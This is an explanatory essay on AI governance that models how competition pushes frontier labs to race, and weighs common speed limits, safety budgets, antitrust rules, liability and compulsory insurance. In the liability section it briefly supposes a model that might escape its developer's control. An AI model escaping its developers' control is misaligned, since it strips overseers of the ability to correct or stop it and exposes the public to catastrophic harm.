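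A promise by all three labs wouldn't be enough either. When all three are going slowly, each could improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up, so somebody has to enforce the rule.

The strictest rule in the table would also cause a long delay. It would stretch the period from 18 to 69 months, and Gan does not count what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years for better AI. A rule that could delay the labs by no more than 12 months would at best lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 per cent. The benefit is also smaller when the danger is smaller. If the probability at full speed were 25 per cent, the strictest rule would lower it to about 4 per cent.

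### Why labs with larger safety budgets race faster

A government could require labs to spend more on safety without limiting the pace of their capability research. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research share to 75 per cent. Recalculating the model with that share held at 50 per cent gives a probability of about 46 per cent.

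The labs speed up because safety work has reduced the danger that another month of waiting would remove, while arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of the prize as much as before. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1 per cent.

The labs in this calculation use every remaining chip for research and leave none for customers. The model omits revenue from services, so this costs them nothing, but a real lab would lose billions of dollars. In practice, a faster race would therefore probably cancel less of the safety gain. Even with the faster race, the larger budget lowers risk by 21 percentage points, so the result is not a reason to avoid spending more on safety.

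Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. Its audits may lead labs to do more safety work, but they don't limit speed, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as it would without them. Writing the audits into law would not change this.

His conclusion depends on what happens after a bad audit. If the auditor can only publish a report, the lab still decides how fast to develop its models, but an auditor who can stop a training run also limits that pace. A law could also require every lab to spend at least 60 days on testing before a release, although labs that finished early might use the remaining time to train their next model.

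### Fewer labs, fewer chips or a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four other ways to change the race, and each helps only in some markets.

The first is consolidation, since firms with fewer rivals put more of their resources into safety. But mergers also leave customers with fewer alternatives to a careless lab. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, Europe's top competition official thinks competition makes AI safer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release a system too early to gain an advantage over rivals, or too late because each is waiting to learn from another's experience. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

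Limits on computing power reduce the risk only in crowded markets, because a few well-funded firms can afford more safety work. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would first have to judge whether the industry has too many firms or too few chips, and a wrong judgment would increase the risk.

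A firm can also help by credibly committing to develop more slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too. This is more encouraging than Gan's result, but the rivals have to believe the commitment, and Anthropic's general pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

The fourth possibility is a public project that puts safety before speed, which could also make private firms more cautious. Later governments would have to keep that priority, because a president who wanted to beat China at any cost would turn the project into another competitor in the race.

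Labs could also publish all their capability findings immediately. In Gan's model, this slows them to the same pace as the strictest common rule, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research moves all of them forward. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores some of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could use anything they published.

### Rivals abroad

An American rule would not bind developers in China. Donald Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

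Gan's numbers illustrate why this worries people. If two of the three labs obeyed the strictest rule while the third, in another country, continued at full speed, the third would finish 51 months earlier and have about a 96 per cent chance of the prize. The probability of catastrophe would still be about 40 per cent, more than half of what it would be if no lab obeyed the rule.

However, a lab so far ahead would have less reason to hurry and might slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) more broadly disputes the usual case for racing, which is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma where each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people who favour racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint may be in a country's own interest.

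The disagreement is largely about how the other government would respond, and public statements are poor evidence of that. China says it wants cooperation, but the state newspaper China Daily called the American labs' proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

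Inspections could reassure both countries for a time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when a country may be tempted to rush to finish first.

### Cartels and leaders who want to stay ahead

Even within one country, competition law may prevent labs from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids rivals from unreasonably restraining trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts condemn an agreement that only limits output without considering its benefits, but they weigh benefits against harms when the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration. Labs that jointly pay for safety research but each set their own timetable therefore face much less legal risk than labs that agree to slow down, although an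 agreement to slow down would do more to end the race.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI made an illegal agreement in September 2026, when the companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That would leave each lab only the option of slowing down alone, which is the weak one in Gan's table.

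Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that they need no exemption because the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men.

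Kanter may be right, but companies have little official guidance on where the limits are. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that it had not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May 2026. A law that imposed the same waiting time on every lab would avoid most of this uncertainty, because the labs would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

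Antitrust law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. AI labs that agreed on a standard set of tests might similarly agree not to run any others. An antitrust exemption should therefore allow labs to agree on a minimum level of testing but not a maximum.

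Critics of the labs think the leading ones want a pause to stay ahead. Clubic reports that David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the leading lab would keep its lead if every lab slowed down equally.

But a company may also want a common rule because it would like to be more careful and competition keeps it from doing so alone, as Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy. It would make the same speeches with either motive, so a better test is whether the leading lab would accept a limit that starts at a certain level of capability. Such a limit would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

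### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. If the developer expects to lose in court after an accident, it has a reason to spend money on safety checks today.

Suppose a check costs $100m and lowers the chance of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent. The accident would do $10bn of damage to the public. A developer that must pay for all the damage runs the check, because it lowers the expected damages by $200m (0.02 × $10bn), which is more than the check costs.

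If the developer has only $3bn, it can't lose more than that, so the check saves it $60m on average (0.02 × $3bn). The developer therefore skips the check, and if harm occurs, the victims bear the other $7bn in losses.

A developer with plenty of money may also skip the check. Suppose the court case ends four years later, and the manager who decides on the check has a 2.5 per cent chance of leaving in any month, as in the earlier example. The manager then has a 30 per cent chance of still being there when it ends (0.975^48). A manager who ignored everything after leaving would value the $200m saving at $59m. The owners could correct this by deferring the manager's pay, and liability gives them a reason to do so.

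The largest labs could now pay a $10bn judgment; Anthropic raised eight times that much in its share sale. Their limited assets matter mainly in disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. But a small developer with a dangerous model might be unable to pay for a much smaller accident.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless argues that well-designed liability can deter developers from risking even human extinction, although nobody would be left to sue. The same flaw in a system might cause either a limited disaster or extinction, and a developer doesn't know the odds of each. Fear of paying for a limited disaster would then make the developer more careful about both. This is plausible for a model that might escape its developer's control, but less so if the developer believes that limited disasters are unlikely or would cost it little.

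Liability would not remove the prize for being first, and in Gan's model that prize alone left a 33 per cent probability of catastrophe. Even this figure overstates how much liability would help, because the catastrophe in the model destroys every lab and leaves nobody to pay damages.

Victims also have to prove their case, which is easier when one person has been harmed and there is a record of what the system said. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The lawsuit may have sped up the decision, though the bad publicity alone could have done so. Someone infected with an engineered virus would find it much harder to show which model, if any, had helped to make it.

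Fear of lawsuits can discourage safety checks, since a victim's lawyers may use a bad test result to show that the developer knew about a danger. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to run standard tests as negligence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly addresses the problem. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. A developer could still avoid creating such evidence by not running the tests.

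Regional governments that use AI face less risk from lawsuits. Many American states limit how much people can claim from public bodies, so a state agency that harms someone with an untested system may pay for only part of the damage.

### Paying for distant risks today

An insurance premium turns a possible loss in the future into a bill this year. In simplified form,

premium = p × L × (1 + k)

where p is the chance of an accident during the year, L is the loss and k covers the insurer's expenses and profit. Take the same $10bn accident, and suppose that the chances refer to one year and k is 0.25. The developer pays $625m without the check and $375m with it. The $100m check therefore saves $250m immediately, which even a manager who plans to leave next year would notice.

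If the law required cover for the full $10bn, a developer with only $3bn would pay the same premium. Compulsory insurance can therefore close both gaps in liability, if insurers can offer enough cover and price it correctly.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen, how much they cost and whether a particular client is riskier than others. Car insurers learn this from millions of similar accidents. Frontier AI has a short record of serious accidents, and developers replace their models so often that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

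The insurer also needs to know how many claims could arrive together. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1m loss each year. If the losses are independent, it will pay about $100m a year and almost never more than $130m. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, it will pay nothing in most years but owe $10bn once in a hundred years on average. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

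An insurer that understands the risk may become an effective inspector. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, both insured boilers and sent engineers to inspect them. Boilers were similar enough that what its engineers learned from one explosion could help them prevent others. AI insurers could employ evaluators in the same way, but an insurer that demanded expensive tests might lose clients to one that required only a questionnaire.

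### What insurers offered in 2026

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

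Specialist cover was also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs poorly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, which makes it the closest modern equivalent of the boiler insurers.

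These products mainly protect businesses against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information. Cover for developers was much smaller than the harm their systems might do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter disputed the figure. Cover of $300m would pay for 3 per cent of the harm from the accident in the example.

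The nuclear industry offers one way to increase the amount of cover. American law requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to buy about $500m of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all reactor operators share the excess, up to a total of about $16bn. A similar arrangement would give each AI lab a financial reason to care how its rivals test their models. But only a few frontier labs could share the cost, and the nuclear law also limits the industry's liability, so the public would still bear the largest losses.

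### Which design fits which cause

| Design | Impatience | Harm to others | Prize for being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on speed or minimum testing time | Stops managers from skipping the wait | Helps, especially if a government sets the limit for the public's benefit | Addresses it directly |
| Compulsory safety budget | Helps if managers can't relabel other spending | Helps | Leaves it in place |
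| Fewer labs | Little effect | Each lab counts more of the industry's losses | Usually weakens it |
| Liability | Helps only if the cost reaches the people who decide | Addresses it, up to the developer's assets | Leaves it in place |
| Compulsory insurance | Addresses it if checks lower the premium | Addresses it, up to the limit of the cover | Leaves it in place |

Liability and insurance can still make a check worthwhile when the prize is small. In the earlier example, with a prize of $6bn, a month's delay cost a lab about $100m on average. If the $100m check took a month, it would cost about $200m in total, less than the $250m it would save on the premium. With a prize of $60bn, the month's delay would cost $1bn, and the lab would skip the check and pay the higher premium. Only a rule that made its rivals wait too would remove the cost of the delay.

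A regional government can use some of these designs without waiting for a national law. It could require insurance from any developer that sells within its borders, wherever the developer is based, and buy AI for its own offices only from suppliers whose insurer has seen the test results. It has much less power over a race between labs in different states and countries. A national rule would also help the regions, because a company could no longer avoid a safety check by moving to another state.
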